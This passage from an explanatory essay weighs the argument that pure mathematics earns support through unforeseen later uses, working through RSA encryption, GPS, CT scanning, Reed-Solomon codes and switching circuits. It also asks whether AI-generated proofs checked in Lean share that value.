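# The Practical Value of Pure Mathematics, and Whether AI-Generated Mathematics Shares It

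## What mathematicians produce and why it is valued

Pure mathematics is mathematics pursued without a practical application as its aim. Applied mathematics starts from a problem outside the subject, such as the load on a bridge or the path of a shell. The distinction is loose, and Carl Friedrich Gauss's generation hardly made it in the early nineteenth century. Much mathematics that began as pure later found practical use, meaning use outside mathematics, in science, technology, medicine, commerce or war. The argument from later usefulness is that pure mathematics deserves support because much of it found practical uses that nobody foresaw. In 2026 AI systems began to solve open problems by the hundred, some with proofs that computers accept but no person has followed. Whether the argument covers these results depends on what mathematicians produce and why people value it.

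### Conjectures, theorems, proofs and concepts

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that no whole number except 1 and itself divides exactly: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and so on. Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago that there are infinitely many of them. The English number theorist G. H. Hardy (1940), in *A Mathematician's Apology*, set out the proof as a specimen of first-rate mathematics. Suppose that the primes do run out, and call the largest one P. Multiply all the primes together and add 1:

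Q = (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × … × P) + 1

Dividing Q by any prime in the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides Q. But every whole number above 1 has at least one prime factor (for a prime, that factor is itself), so Q has a prime factor that is not in the list. This contradicts the assumption that the list contained every prime.

A theorem is a statement with a proof, such as the statement that there are infinitely many primes. A proof derives the statement from definitions and earlier theorems, and ultimately from axioms, the few statements that mathematicians agree to start from. Listing primes could never prove that there are infinitely many, because any list stops somewhere.

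A conjecture is a statement that someone believes is true but nobody has proved. In Euclid's proof, Q is the product of the primes on a list, plus 1. When the list contains every prime up to 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11, Q is 3, 7, 31, 211 or 2,311. These are all prime, so a reader might conjecture that Q is always prime. But adding 13 to the list gives 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which is 59 × 509. This is a counterexample, a single case that shows a general statement to be false. Euclid's proof still holds because it only requires Q to have a prime factor that is not on the list.

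The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Nobody has proved it, but mathematicians have proved weaker versions that allow a larger gap. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, the first such proof for any fixed distance. By 2014 a large collaboration had reduced the figure to 246. OpenAI's *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes*, from September 2026, reduces it to 186, and the company credits the proof to its model GPT-6 Astra.

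Mathematicians also produce concepts, which are easy to overlook because nobody proves them. A concept here means a definition that organises many facts, such as the definition of a prime. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, so 666 can only be 2 × 3 × 3 × 37. The definition excludes 1 because otherwise anyone could add as many 1s to the product as they liked, and there would no longer be a single answer. A good definition is valued for what people can do with it. Hardy similarly thought that theorems should connect ideas that have links to many others. His example of a theorem that fails to do this was that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-figure numbers that are multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). This can be proved, but not much follows from it.

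### Checking a proof

Most proofs reach other mathematicians as papers in ordinary prose and symbols. The author submits the paper to a journal, which asks referees who specialize in the same area to look for errors and give an opinion. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls one limit of this system a "trust bottleneck". No researcher can personally check every result that their work builds on, so they rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Mistakes do get into print, and Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026) notes that people find them when they try to reuse the result.

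In a formal proof, the author writes the statement and the reasoning in a precise logical language, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. The most widely used proof assistant is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, dates from 2017, according to the history in *About* by Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean. By August 2026, according to Rothgang's figures, Mathlib held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors, though software had generated many of the entries.

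To prove something in Lean, a user imports the relevant parts of Mathlib, writes the statement, and then writes the proof using tactics, which are small programs that fill in routine steps. A compact program called the kernel then checks the finished proof, so an accidental bug in a tactic does not let a false theorem through. Users can leave a gap in a proof by typing "sorry", but a simple command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which reveals any gap in its proof or in the results it relies on.

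Lean's home page gives Euclid's theorem as an example, in the form that for every whole number n, there is a prime greater than n. The proof uses Euclid's idea, but it adds 1 to n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, instead of to the product of the primes.

Somebody still has to check that this form means the same as "there are infinitely many primes". According to Lean's reference manual, the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. For example, the definition on the home page counts n as prime if it is greater than 1 and no k strictly between 1 and n divides n. Suppose someone swapped the last two letters, so that the condition read "n does not divide k". No number divides a smaller positive one, so every number above 1 would count as prime. Lean would correctly accept a proof that there are infinitely many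 "primes", but the theorem would mean only that there are infinitely many whole numbers.

Lean's developers say its ordinary check is enough for everyday work by honest users. They put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones, and recommend a tool called comparator for both. A trusted person first writes the statement in a separate file. Comparator then confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement using only permitted axioms, and can run the proof through several independently written kernels. These checks would not catch a mistake the person made in writing the statement.

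Formal checking can now be faster than refereeing. In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues took three weeks to formalise a proof of Marton's conjecture, which concerns sets with unusually few distinct sums, and finished before submitting the paper. Rothgang lists two other results from 2022 and 2023 that had formal proofs before the referees reported. Older theorems are also being formalised. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s.

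Referees judge whether a paper is interesting as well as whether it is correct. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University and former editor of the journal *Experimental Mathematics*, told the Simons Foundation that these are separate questions for a journal. Lean checks only correctness, so it will certify even a trivial statement such as 17 plus 18 equals 35.

### Enjoyment, understanding and practical use

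People value correct mathematics for broadly three reasons. One is enjoyment. Mathematicians like working on problems, and many find theorems and proofs beautiful in much the way other people find music beautiful. Hardy thought this taste was common, and pointed to the popularity of chess problems and newspaper puzzles.

Mathematicians also produce understanding, which means grasping why a result holds well enough to explain it, adapt it and use its ideas elsewhere. The geometer William Thurston considered this the real product of mathematics. For example, someone who understands Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes can adapt it to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The theorem alone doesn't show how to do this. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3. Given any finite list of primes that leave 3, multiplying them together,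 then multiplying by 4 and subtracting 1, gives an odd number that also leaves 3. Numbers that leave 1 always multiply to give another number that leaves 1, so at least one prime factor of the result must leave 3. That factor cannot be on the list, because it would then have to divide 1. Starting from 3, 7 and 11, this gives 923, which is 13 × 71, and 71 is the new prime.

Practical use is the remaining reason, and probably the one that carries furthest with people who are not mathematicians.

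Until recently there was little need to separate the three, because anyone who proved an important theorem had normally also understood it and acquired skills to pass on to students. AI systems that prove theorems break that connection. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Baker wrote in September 2026 that the profession has no agreed account of its value to society and has long used some goods as proxies for others. Baker argues that the main point of doing mathematics is to improve human understanding, and that discovering truths is a further goal that AI will also serve.

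### Hardy's case for "real" mathematics

Hardy published the *Apology*, a defence in the old sense of the word, in November 1940. He was in his sixties and believed his creative work was over. He wanted to justify a life spent on pure mathematics without appealing to its applications.

Hardy defended mathematics for its beauty and permanence. Beauty came first, since "there is no permanent place in the world for ugly mathematics". He found unexpectedness, inevitability and economy in Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and he disliked proofs that work through a long list of cases. A theorem also had to be serious, meaning that its ideas had some generality and depth. He thought mathematics that passed these tests would outlast literature, and wrote that "Archimedes will be remembered when Aeschylus is forgotten" because languages die and mathematical ideas do not. He had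 less regard for exposition, which he described on his first page as work for "second-rate minds". That ranking leaves little room for valuing the understanding that one person gives another.

Hardy divided mathematics into "real" and "trivial", a different distinction from pure and applied, since he counted the physicists Maxwell, Einstein and Dirac among the real mathematicians. Trivial mathematics is what engineers need, such as school algebra, calculus and some mechanics. It is useful, but Hardy found it dull. He thought real mathematics was almost wholly useless. He said an engineer could be perfectly happy with only the primes below 1,000,000,000, of which there are about 50.8 million.

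Hardy's claim that real mathematics is useless has held up better than his claim that it is harmless. He defined useful knowledge as knowledge likely to add to human comfort "now or in the comparatively near future", so a use that arrives a century later does not strictly contradict him. He also knew that physicists had found unforeseen uses for matrices and groups, and allowed that "time may change all this". But he wrote that "Real mathematics has no effects on war", and thought it very unlikely that anyone would find a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity for many years. Nuclear weapons and modern cryptography have overturned that forecast. His claim about the beauty of mathematics does not depend on its being harmless. He had never gloried in uselessness for its own sake, and said that if number theory could relieve suffering, no mathematician would be foolish enough to regret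 it.

### Flexner's defence of free inquiry

Abraham Flexner was the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which paid scholars to work on whatever they chose. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Flexner (1939) recounted a conversation with George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who had named the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi as the most useful worker in science. Flexner replied that Marconi's share in radio was practically negligible. He credited James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetism in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected electromagnetic waves in 1887 and 1888, and said that neither had thought about practical use.

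Flexner's mathematical examples follow the same pattern. Gauss worked on non-Euclidean geometry, in which the usual rule about parallel lines fails, but did not dare to publish for 25 years. Relativity would have been impossible without this work. Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, began as an abstraction with no application and became the basis of the quantum theory of spectroscopy.

Flexner concluded from such cases that, at least in bacteriology, the benefits could never have come about if the researchers had been preoccupied with use. His own essay contains evidence against that. By his account, Louis Pasteur drew theoretical conclusions from the troubles of French vineyards and breweries. The theory of probability, which Flexner credits with giving insurance its scientific basis, came from mathematicians who wanted to make sense of gambling. A weaker claim still holds, that curiosity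 leads to some useful results nobody could have ordered in advance.

Like Hardy, Flexner did not justify research by its later uses. He denied that everything done in laboratories would find a use, admitted that some money would be wasted, and held that a mathematical truth, like a poem or a symphony, needs no further defence. But he expected uses to keep coming, whereas Hardy thought the best mathematics would mostly have none. People who justify research by its later uses cite Flexner's examples but omit his disclaimer.

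Both men were writing about work that people did and enjoyed. If enjoyment were the only value of mathematics, a theorem that a machine proved and nobody read would be worth very little. The case for it therefore has to rest on its practical use or on the understanding people can still gain from it.

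## Abstract mathematics that later found practical use

The argument from later usefulness rests mostly on a handful of cases in which mathematics with no practical aim became part of a technology. Five of the best known concern encryption, satellite navigation, medical scanning, error correction and computer circuits. Later users might take a concept, such as a new kind of geometry, or the statement of a theorem, which they can apply without following its proof. Using a method of proof is harder, because they have to understand the argument. Wu (2026), in *On the past and future of math*, argues that applications draw mostly on concepts, at about the level of an undergraduate course, and much less often on particular theorems.

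### Remainders and RSA encryption

In 1640 Pierre de Fermat, a lawyer in Toulouse who did mathematics in his spare time, wrote to Bernard Frénicle de Bessy that if a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For example, if p = 5 and a = 2, then 2^4 = 16, which is 3 × 5 + 1. Fermat did not include a proof.

Fermat was interested in perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Euclid had shown how to make a perfect number from any prime of the form 2^n − 1, so Fermat wanted quick ways to tell whether such a number was prime. His little theorem shortens the search for factors. For example, it implies that any prime dividing 2^37 − 1 must be 1 more than a multiple of 74. The first two primes of that form are 149 and 223, and 223 divides 2^37 − 1, so 2^37 − 1 is not prime.

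The case p = 11, a = 4 illustrates the theorem's short proof. Multiplying each number from 1 to 10 by 4 and taking remainders on division by 11 gives 4, 8, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 10, 3 and 7, which are the numbers from 1 to 10 in a different order. So the product of the ten multiples of 4 leaves the same remainder as the product of the numbers from 1 to 10. But the first product is 4^10 times the second, so 4^10 must leave a remainder of 1.

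Leonhard Euler published the first proof about a century after Fermat's letter, and in 1763 he extended the theorem to divisors that are not prime. Euler's theorem is that if a and n have no common factor except 1, then a^φ(n) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, where φ(n) is how many of the numbers from 1 to n have no factor in common with n except 1.

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, often by sending a courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed a system in which each person publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps a different one for decrypting them, but they had no working example. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied one in 1977 in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. The system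 is now called RSA after their initials. Clifford Cocks of the British intelligence agency GCHQ had found an equivalent system in 1973, but the agency kept it secret until 1997.

Very small numbers are enough to show how RSA works. The person who wants to receive messages does the following:

1. Choose two primes, p = 3 and q = 11, and multiply them to get n = 33.
2. Work out φ(33) = (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. This is how many numbers up to 33 are multiples of neither 3 nor 11.
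3. Choose two numbers whose product is 1 more than a multiple of 20. Here e = 3 and d = 7, since 3 × 7 = 21.
4. Publish n = 33 and e = 3, and keep d = 7 secret.

To send the message 4, someone raises it to the power 3 and takes the remainder on division by 33. The receiver raises the result to the power 7 and takes the remainder again:

4^3 = 64 = 1 × 33 + 31, so the encrypted message is 31.

31^7 = 27,512,614,111 = 833,715,579 × 33 + 4, so the decrypted message is 4.

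Euler's theorem guarantees that decryption recovers the 4. Encrypting and then decrypting raises 4 to the power 3 × 7 = 21, and 4^21 = 4^20 × 4. Because φ(33) = 20, the number 4^20 has a remainder of 1 when divided by 33, so 4^21 has a remainder of 1 × 4 = 4.

Euler's theorem does not cover a message such as 6, which shares the factor 3 with 33. Rivest and colleagues dealt with this by applying Fermat's theorem to each prime separately. Both 6^21 and 6 are divisible by 3. 6^10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, so 6^21 leaves the same remainder as 6. The difference between 6^21 and 6 is therefore a multiple of both 3 and 11, and so of 33. The same method shows that decryption works for every message from 0 to 32.

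The same keys can also sign a message. To sign the message 4, the owner of the secret key raises it to the power 7 and takes the remainder, 16. Anyone can then raise 16 to the public power 3, take the remainder to get 4 back, and conclude that the signer knows the secret key.

An eavesdropper who factored n could work out φ(n) and then d. Factoring 33 is trivial, so Rivest and colleagues recommended primes of about 100 digits each, though Hardy had thought engineers needed none above a billion. The group estimated that the fastest factoring method they knew, at a million operations a second, would take 74 years on a 100-digit number and 3.8 billion years on a 200-digit one. With better methods and computers, researchers factored a 200-digit number in 2005, and keys now usually have at least 617 digits.

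Finding large primes is much easier. The prime number theorem, another result in pure mathematics, describes roughly how common primes are among numbers of a given size. Two mathematicians proved it independently in 1896, and Rivest and colleagues used it to calculate that finding a 100-digit prime would require testing about 115 odd numbers.

RSA uses proved results in number theory, but it also depends on factoring being slow, which no one has proved. For that, the RSA paper relied on the fact that famous mathematicians, including Fermat and Adrien-Marie Legendre, had worked on the problem over three centuries without finding a fast method.

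Wu lists RSA as an application of modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, which Gauss set out systematically in 1801. RSA also needed Euler's theorem, which explains why decryption recovers the original message. Wu is right that the theorem is now undergraduate material, and a programmer can use it without knowing a proof.

### Curved space, relativity and GPS

Flexner traced relativity back to Gauss's non-Euclidean geometry. A more direct source is a lecture that Bernhard Riemann gave at Göttingen in June 1854 to qualify as a university teacher. Riemann had offered three topics, and Gauss chose the one on the foundations of geometry. The lecture first appeared in print in 1868, after Riemann's death.

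William Kingdon Clifford translated Riemann's lecture on geometry into English in 1873, and a version of that translation is online as *Riemann's Bases of Geometry*. Riemann wanted to know which properties of space follow from the idea of something with three dimensions, and which we can learn only by measuring. He concluded that Euclid's geometry was one possibility among many, and that the properties of real space "are only to be deduced from experience". *Physics in Riemann's mathematical papers* (2017) describes him as a mathematician, physicist and philosopher. He was not trying to build anything, but his question was partly about the physical world, so this is a less pure example than Fermat's theorem.

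Riemann started from the length of a very short line. On a flat sheet of paper, Pythagoras's theorem gives the length ds of a short step that goes dx across and dy up:

ds² = dx² + dy²

On a globe of radius R, with latitude θ and longitude λ, the formula becomes:

ds² = R² dθ² + R² cos²θ dλ²

The second term shrinks towards the poles, because lines of longitude get closer together there. Riemann allowed any number of dimensions and let the coefficients vary from place to place in any smooth way, as long as ds² was always positive. The formula has up to three coefficients in two dimensions and up to ten in four.

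These coefficients determine how curved the space is at each point, and someone inside the space can detect the curvature. For example, measured along the ground, the equator is a circle centred on the North Pole with a radius of about 10,000 km. On a flat surface, such a circle would be about 62,800 km around, but the equator is only about 40,000 km. Gauss had already shown how to measure the curvature of a surface from within, and Riemann extended the idea to spaces of three or more dimensions, which nobody can look at from outside.

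Einstein realised in 1907 that a person in a small closed box could not tell gravity from acceleration, and he spent years looking for a theory of gravity that incorporated this. In 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, directed him to Riemann's geometry and the methods of calculation Elwin Christoffel, Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had since developed for it. In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, the ten coefficients of a four-dimensional geometry describe gravity. Einstein had to alter Riemann's concept, because time enters the formula for ds² with the opposite sign to space. This means ds² can be negative, which Riemann had ruled out.

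The best-known everyday application of general relativity is GPS, the Global Positioning System. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver calculates its distance from a satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light. An error of 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in a satellite's clock makes the distance wrong by about 3 metres.

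Relativity affects the clocks on GPS satellites in two ways. A clock moving at speed v runs slow by a fraction v²/2c², where c is the speed of light. At the satellites' speed of about 3.9 km a second, this fraction is about 8.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or roughly 7 microseconds (millionths of a second) a day. A clock also runs faster where the gravitational potential is higher, and 20,000 km above the ground it gains about 45 microseconds a day. The net gain is about 38 microseconds a day. Engineers therefore set the clocks before launch to run at 10.22999999543 MHz instead of 10.23 MHz, so that they keep time with clocks on the ground once in orbit.

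GPS World's *Inside the box* argues convincingly that a receiver would still get its position right without the correction, even though its measured distance to each satellite would be up to 11 km too short. A receiver's own clock is inaccurate, so the receiver solves for its clock error along with its three position coordinates, using signals from at least four satellites. If every distance is wrong by the same amount, the receiver attributes the whole discrepancy to its clock. Physicists often give 11 km, the distance light travels in 38 microseconds, as the position error that would build up each day. A page from Ohio State University puts the error at about 10 km a day, and the physicist Neil Ashby wrote in Physics Today in 2002 that it would exceed 11 km after one day.

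Without corrections for relativity, the time GPS reports would be wrong by up to 38 microseconds a day, making it useless to people who need time accurate to within 100 nanoseconds. Positions would also be somewhat wrong, because the satellites' orbits are slightly elliptical and each satellite's speed and height vary on a different schedule. For an orbit with an eccentricity of 0.02, ignoring this variation would put the measured distance to the satellite out by up to 15 metres.

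When the first GPS satellite went up in 1977, some of the people involved were unsure how large the relativistic effect would be, or even whether it would make the clock run fast or slow. The engineers therefore made the clock adjustable after launch. They let it run uncorrected for three weeks and, by Ashby's account, found that it ran fast by 4.425 parts in ten billion, within 1% of the prediction.

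Engineers could in principle have corrected the GPS clocks from measurements alone. The main corrections do not depend on Riemann's geometry either. The daily correction of 7 microseconds comes from special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, and he derived the effect of gravity on clocks from an idea he had in 1907, before Grossmann told him about Riemann. Curved space directly affects the signals by only a fraction of a nanosecond. Einstein's theory of gravity is built on Riemann's geometry, but GPS is a weaker example of that geometry's practical use than the popular account suggests.

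### Line integrals and CT scanning

An ordinary X-ray picture shows everything along a ray's path at the same spot. Computed tomography (CT) instead reconstructs a slice through the body from many X-ray measurements taken at different angles. The Austrian mathematician Johann Radon solved the underlying mathematical problem in 1917.

Suppose every point in a plane has a number, such as a density, and someone knows only the total along each straight line. Radon proved that these totals are enough to recover the number at every point. Mathematicians had already answered a similar question about great circles on a sphere, and Radon's paper also covered several generalisations of the plane problem. According to Cormack's *Early Two-Dimensional Reconstruction and Recent Topics Stemming from It* (1979), the few mathematicians who knew of Radon's result before the 1960s used it in the theory of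 partial differential equations.

To find the value f at a point P, take all the lines at a distance q from P and call the average of their totals F(q). Radon's formula is:

f(P) = −(1/π) ∫ dF(q)/q, with q running from 0 to infinity

The formula adds up the changes in the average as the lines move away from P, giving more weight to changes close to P. A disc of radius 1 with density 1 everywhere and P at its centre gives a simple check. A line at distance q from the centre crosses a length 2√(1 − q²) of the disc, so F(q) = 2√(1 − q²). Dividing its rate of change by q gives −2/√(1 − q²), which integrates to −π from 0 to 1. Multiplying by −1/π gives 1, the correct density.

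X-rays can measure the total absorption along a path because each layer of tissue absorbs a fixed fraction of the beam that reaches it. The fractions that pass through successive layers multiply, so their logarithms add. For example, two layers that each halve the beam leave a quarter of it. If a beam enters with intensity I₀ and leaves with intensity I, the total absorption is ln(I₀/I).

A slice of four squares shows why the scanner needs several angles. Suppose the absorption is 1 and 2 in the top row, and 3 and 5 in the bottom row. Horizontal beams measure totals of 3 and 8, and vertical beams measure 4 and 7. But a slice with 2 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 6 in the bottom row gives the same four totals. A diagonal beam through the top right and bottom left squares distinguishes the two, measuring 5 in the first slice and 3 in the second.

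Allan Cormack was a physics lecturer at the University of Cape Town when the physicist at Groote Schuur Hospital resigned. South African law required a qualified physicist to supervise the use of radioactive isotopes, so Cormack spent a day and a half a week at the hospital in the first half of 1956. He noticed that the charts for planning radiotherapy assumed that the body absorbs radiation evenly, and that doctors needed a map of the real absorption. He looked for a mathematical method of making such a map, found none, and worked one out himself.

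The simplest version, in which absorption depends only on the distance from the centre, leads to an equation that the mathematician Niels Henrik Abel had solved in the 1820s. Cormack broke the general problem into parts that each gave a more complicated equation of the same type, and solved those in a similar way. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of someone adapting an earlier method, though the method was Abel's, not Radon's.

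Cormack's first exact solution magnified small measurement errors as the calculation moved inwards from the edge, so he developed alternatives that coped with noisy data. In 1963 he used a 5 mm beam of gamma rays to test the method on a plastic disc, with an aluminium rim representing the skull and two aluminium discs representing tumours. The results agreed well with the true values, but the test was easy because aluminium absorbs about three times as much gamma radiation as the plastic, a far larger difference than the one between a tumour and healthy tissue.

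Cormack published his work in 1963 and 1964 and received almost no response. He learned of Radon's paper only in the early 1970s, and found that researchers in statistics, radio astronomy and electron microscopy had also encountered the problem. The British engineer Godfrey Hounsfield, who built the first commercial scanner at the company EMI, knew of neither Radon's nor Cormack's work, according to the Nobel Prize's *With a little help from my friends*. Hounsfield's machine scanned its first patient in 1971, and he and Cormack shared the 1979 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

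Radon's formula solves the problem every CT scanner has to solve. The inventors of CT did not get the formula from him, so the case is limited evidence of his paper's value.

### Finite fields and error-correcting codes

Évariste Galois was 18 when he published a short paper on number theory in 1830. He was interested in which equations can be solved by a formula, and in this paper he studied equations between remainders. Some of these have no whole-number solution. Galois invented new symbols to serve as the missing solutions, much as mathematicians use i for the square root of −1, and worked out their arithmetic.

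Galois constructed what mathematicians now call finite fields. A field is a set of numbers or symbols that you can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by 0) under the usual rules. The remainders on division by 7 form a field with seven elements. In this field, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves remainder 1. The remainders on division by 8 do not form a field, because 2 × 4 leaves remainder 0, so no element can serve as 1/2. Galois's construction does give a field with eight elements, and one with p^k elements for any prime p and positive integer k.

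In 1960 Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon, working at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory with funding from the US Army, Navy and Air Force, used finite fields to protect digital messages from errors. In *Polynomial Codes Over Certain Finite Fields*, they treated a message as the coefficients of a polynomial and sent the polynomial's values at more points than were needed to identify it.

A message of two numbers can be encoded as a straight line. Suppose the message is 2 and 3, and all arithmetic uses remainders on division by 7. The line is P(x) = 2 + 3x, and the sender transmits its values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 2, 5, 1 and 4 (since 8 leaves remainder 1 and 11 leaves remainder 4). Interference changes the third number, and the receiver gets 2, 5, 6, 4.

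Any two points determine a line, so the receiver can work out a line from each of the six pairs of points:

| Values of x in the pair | Line through the two points |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 + 3x |
| 0 and 3 | 2 + 3x |
| 1 and 3 | 2 + 3x |
| 0 and 2 | 2 + 2x |
| 1 and 2 | 4 + x |
| 2 and 3 | 3 + 5x |

The line 2 + 3x gets three votes and the others get one each, so the receiver concludes that the message was 2 and 3 and that the third number should have been P(2) = 1. No wrong line can get more than one vote here, because two different lines meet in at most one point. This depends on being able to divide, which is why the code needs a field.

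This example would work for anyone who knew about remainders. Computers, however, store data in groups of bits, and the number of possible values is a power of 2, which is where Galois's other fields come in. Reed and Solomon's own example uses three bits and eight elements. No choice of 0 or 1 for x makes x³ + x + 1 equal 0 when 1 + 1 = 0, so they added a new symbol α that does. Then α³ = α + 1, and the seven powers of α give every element except 0:

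1, α, α², α + 1, α² + α, α² + α + 1, α² + 1

Each element is a sum of some of 1, α and α², so three bits can record it. In a field with 256 elements, one byte (eight bits) can record each element. Using this field, a 252-byte message can be sent as 256 bytes and still be recovered if any two bytes are wrong, whereas sending the message five times would take 1,260 bytes. Working in bytes also helps with scratches and bursts of interference, since six wrong bits in a row can affect at most two bytes.

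The mathematics of Reed-Solomon codes came before the electronics needed to use it. Decoding by taking votes is impractical for long messages, since the receiver would have to solve about 175 million sets of equations for the 252-byte message. *The Ubiquitous Reed-Solomon Codes* (Cipra, 1993) reports that the codes were probably not practical in 1960, and credits the mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp with the efficient decoding method that made them so. The Voyager 2 spacecraft used his method to send back pictures of the outer planets. The method also became the basis for decoding in compact disc players, which could recover from up to 4,000 damaged bits in a row.

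Engineers took from Galois the concept of a finite field and the rules for calculating in one. This case fits Wu's account well. The codes do not use the theory of equations for which Galois is famous, and their decoding methods had to be invented separately.

### The algebra of logic and switching circuits

George Boole published *The Mathematical Analysis of Logic* in 1847. A public dispute between the logicians Augustus De Morgan and Sir William Hamilton had revived his interest in logic, and he wanted to express the laws of reasoning as algebra. He used a letter to stand for selecting the members of a class. If x selects the sheep and y selects the white things, then xy selects the white sheep. Selecting the sheep twice makes no difference, so xx = x. The only ordinary numbers that satisfy this equation are 0 and 1, which Boole used for nothing and everything. Later logicians revised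 the algebra so that 1 + 1 = 1 and applied it to statements, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false.

Claude Shannon learned this algebra as an undergraduate at the University of Michigan, then went to MIT to study electrical engineering. Telephone exchanges and motor controls at the time used large networks of relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. In his master's thesis, *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (1937), Shannon complained that engineers designed these networks by trial and error. Their circuits were seldom the simplest possible and often contained unintended paths for the current.

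Shannon wrote 0 for a closed switch, which lets current through, and 1 for an open one, which blocks it. He wrote two switches in series, one after the other, as X + Y, because they block the current if either is open. He wrote two switches in parallel, side by side, as XY, because they block it only if both are open. X′ stood for a switch that is open exactly when X is closed. These expressions follow the same rules as the algebra of statements, including 1 + 1 = 1, since two open switches in series make an open circuit. Each letter has only two possible values, so anyone can prove a rule by checking every case.

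An engineer could now simplify a circuit on paper. The paper that Shannon (1938) drew from the thesis begins one example with a circuit of 13 contacts:

W + W′(X + Y) + (X + Z)(S + W′ + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V)

W is in series with everything else, so when W is open the rest makes no difference. The rest can therefore assume that W is closed, which means W = 0 and W′ = 1. The bracket S + W′ + Z is then always 1 and drops out of the product, which leaves:

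W + X + Y + (X + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V)

X and Y are now also in series with the remainder, so it can assume that both are 0 and becomes Z(Z′ + S′V). Multiplying out gives ZZ′ + ZS′V. One of Z and Z′ is always closed, so ZZ′ = 0, and the final circuit is:

W + X + Y + ZS′V

It has six contacts and behaves in exactly the same way as the original.

The thesis also included designs for an electric combination lock, a vote counter and a circuit that adds numbers in base two. Adding two binary digits is a matter of logic, because the last digit of the sum is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and a 1 is carried if both are. Each condition can be built as an arrangement of switches. Computers still do arithmetic by combining such operations, with transistors in place of relays.

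Shannon borrowed theorems from logic as well as notation, including De Morgan's rule that (X + Y)′ = X′Y′. He pointed out that "any theorem of the calculus of propositions is also a true theorem" about relay circuits. Other engineers, including Akira Nakashima in Japan and Victor Shestakov in the Soviet Union, were reaching similar results. The theorems Shannon borrowed were easy to prove, and an engineer could have found them by checking cases. It was harder to see that switches and logical statements obey the same algebra.

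### Gaps, motives and what was carried over

The length of each gap depends on where the count starts and stops, so the table gives the dates.

| Case | Gap in years | Original motive | What was carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's and Euler's theorems → RSA encryption | 337 from Fermat's letter (1640) and 214 from Euler's extension (1763) to 1977 | Finding factors of numbers of the form 2^n − 1, in the study of perfect numbers | The statement of a theorem |
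| Riemann's curved spaces → general relativity and GPS | 61 from the lecture (1854) to general relativity (1915), 123 to the first GPS satellite (1977) | Finding out which properties of space are necessary and which we can learn only by measuring | A concept, which Einstein altered, though the main GPS corrections do not depend on it |
| Radon's inversion formula → CT scanning | 46 from Radon's paper (1917) to Cormack's first paper (1963), 54 to the first patient scan (1971) | A geometrical problem related to earlier work on the sphere | Nothing directly from Radon, since Cormack solved the problem again by adapting Abel's method |
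| Galois's finite fields → Reed-Solomon codes | 130, from 1830 to 1960 | Solving equations between remainders that have no whole-number solution | A concept and its rules of calculation |
| Boole's algebra of logic → switching circuits | 90, from 1847 to 1937 | Expressing the laws of reasoning as algebra | A concept, together with the statements of simple theorems |

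## How much the historical cases prove

Devlin, a mathematician who began in set theory and later turned to practical problems, argues that pure research into esoteric topics can help bring about revolutions in society. The cases of encryption, relativity, scanning, error correction and circuits show that this sometimes happens, but anyone deciding what to fund also needs to know how often, and what would have happened otherwise. To get from the cases to a conclusion about funding, the argument from later usefulness needs four premises:

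1. A worthwhile share of pure mathematics eventually finds practical use, and not just a few famous pieces of it.
2. The people who use it could not easily have worked out the mathematics for themselves when they needed it.
3. Mathematics developed without regard to use has some reason to fit the world, so the pattern should continue.
4. The expected benefit, after allowing for the odds and the wait, exceeds the cost and compares well with other ways of spending the money.

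### How much mathematics reaches practical use

The historical cases are famous because they succeeded. Engineers remember Boole because computers run on his algebra, and people forget the ideas from 1847 that led nowhere. Five successes could have come from fifty comparable ideas or five million, so they don't show how often such ideas prove useful. Adding more success stories would not remove this selection bias. A better test takes a large body of research, chosen without regard to whether it proved useful, and counts how much of it somebody used.

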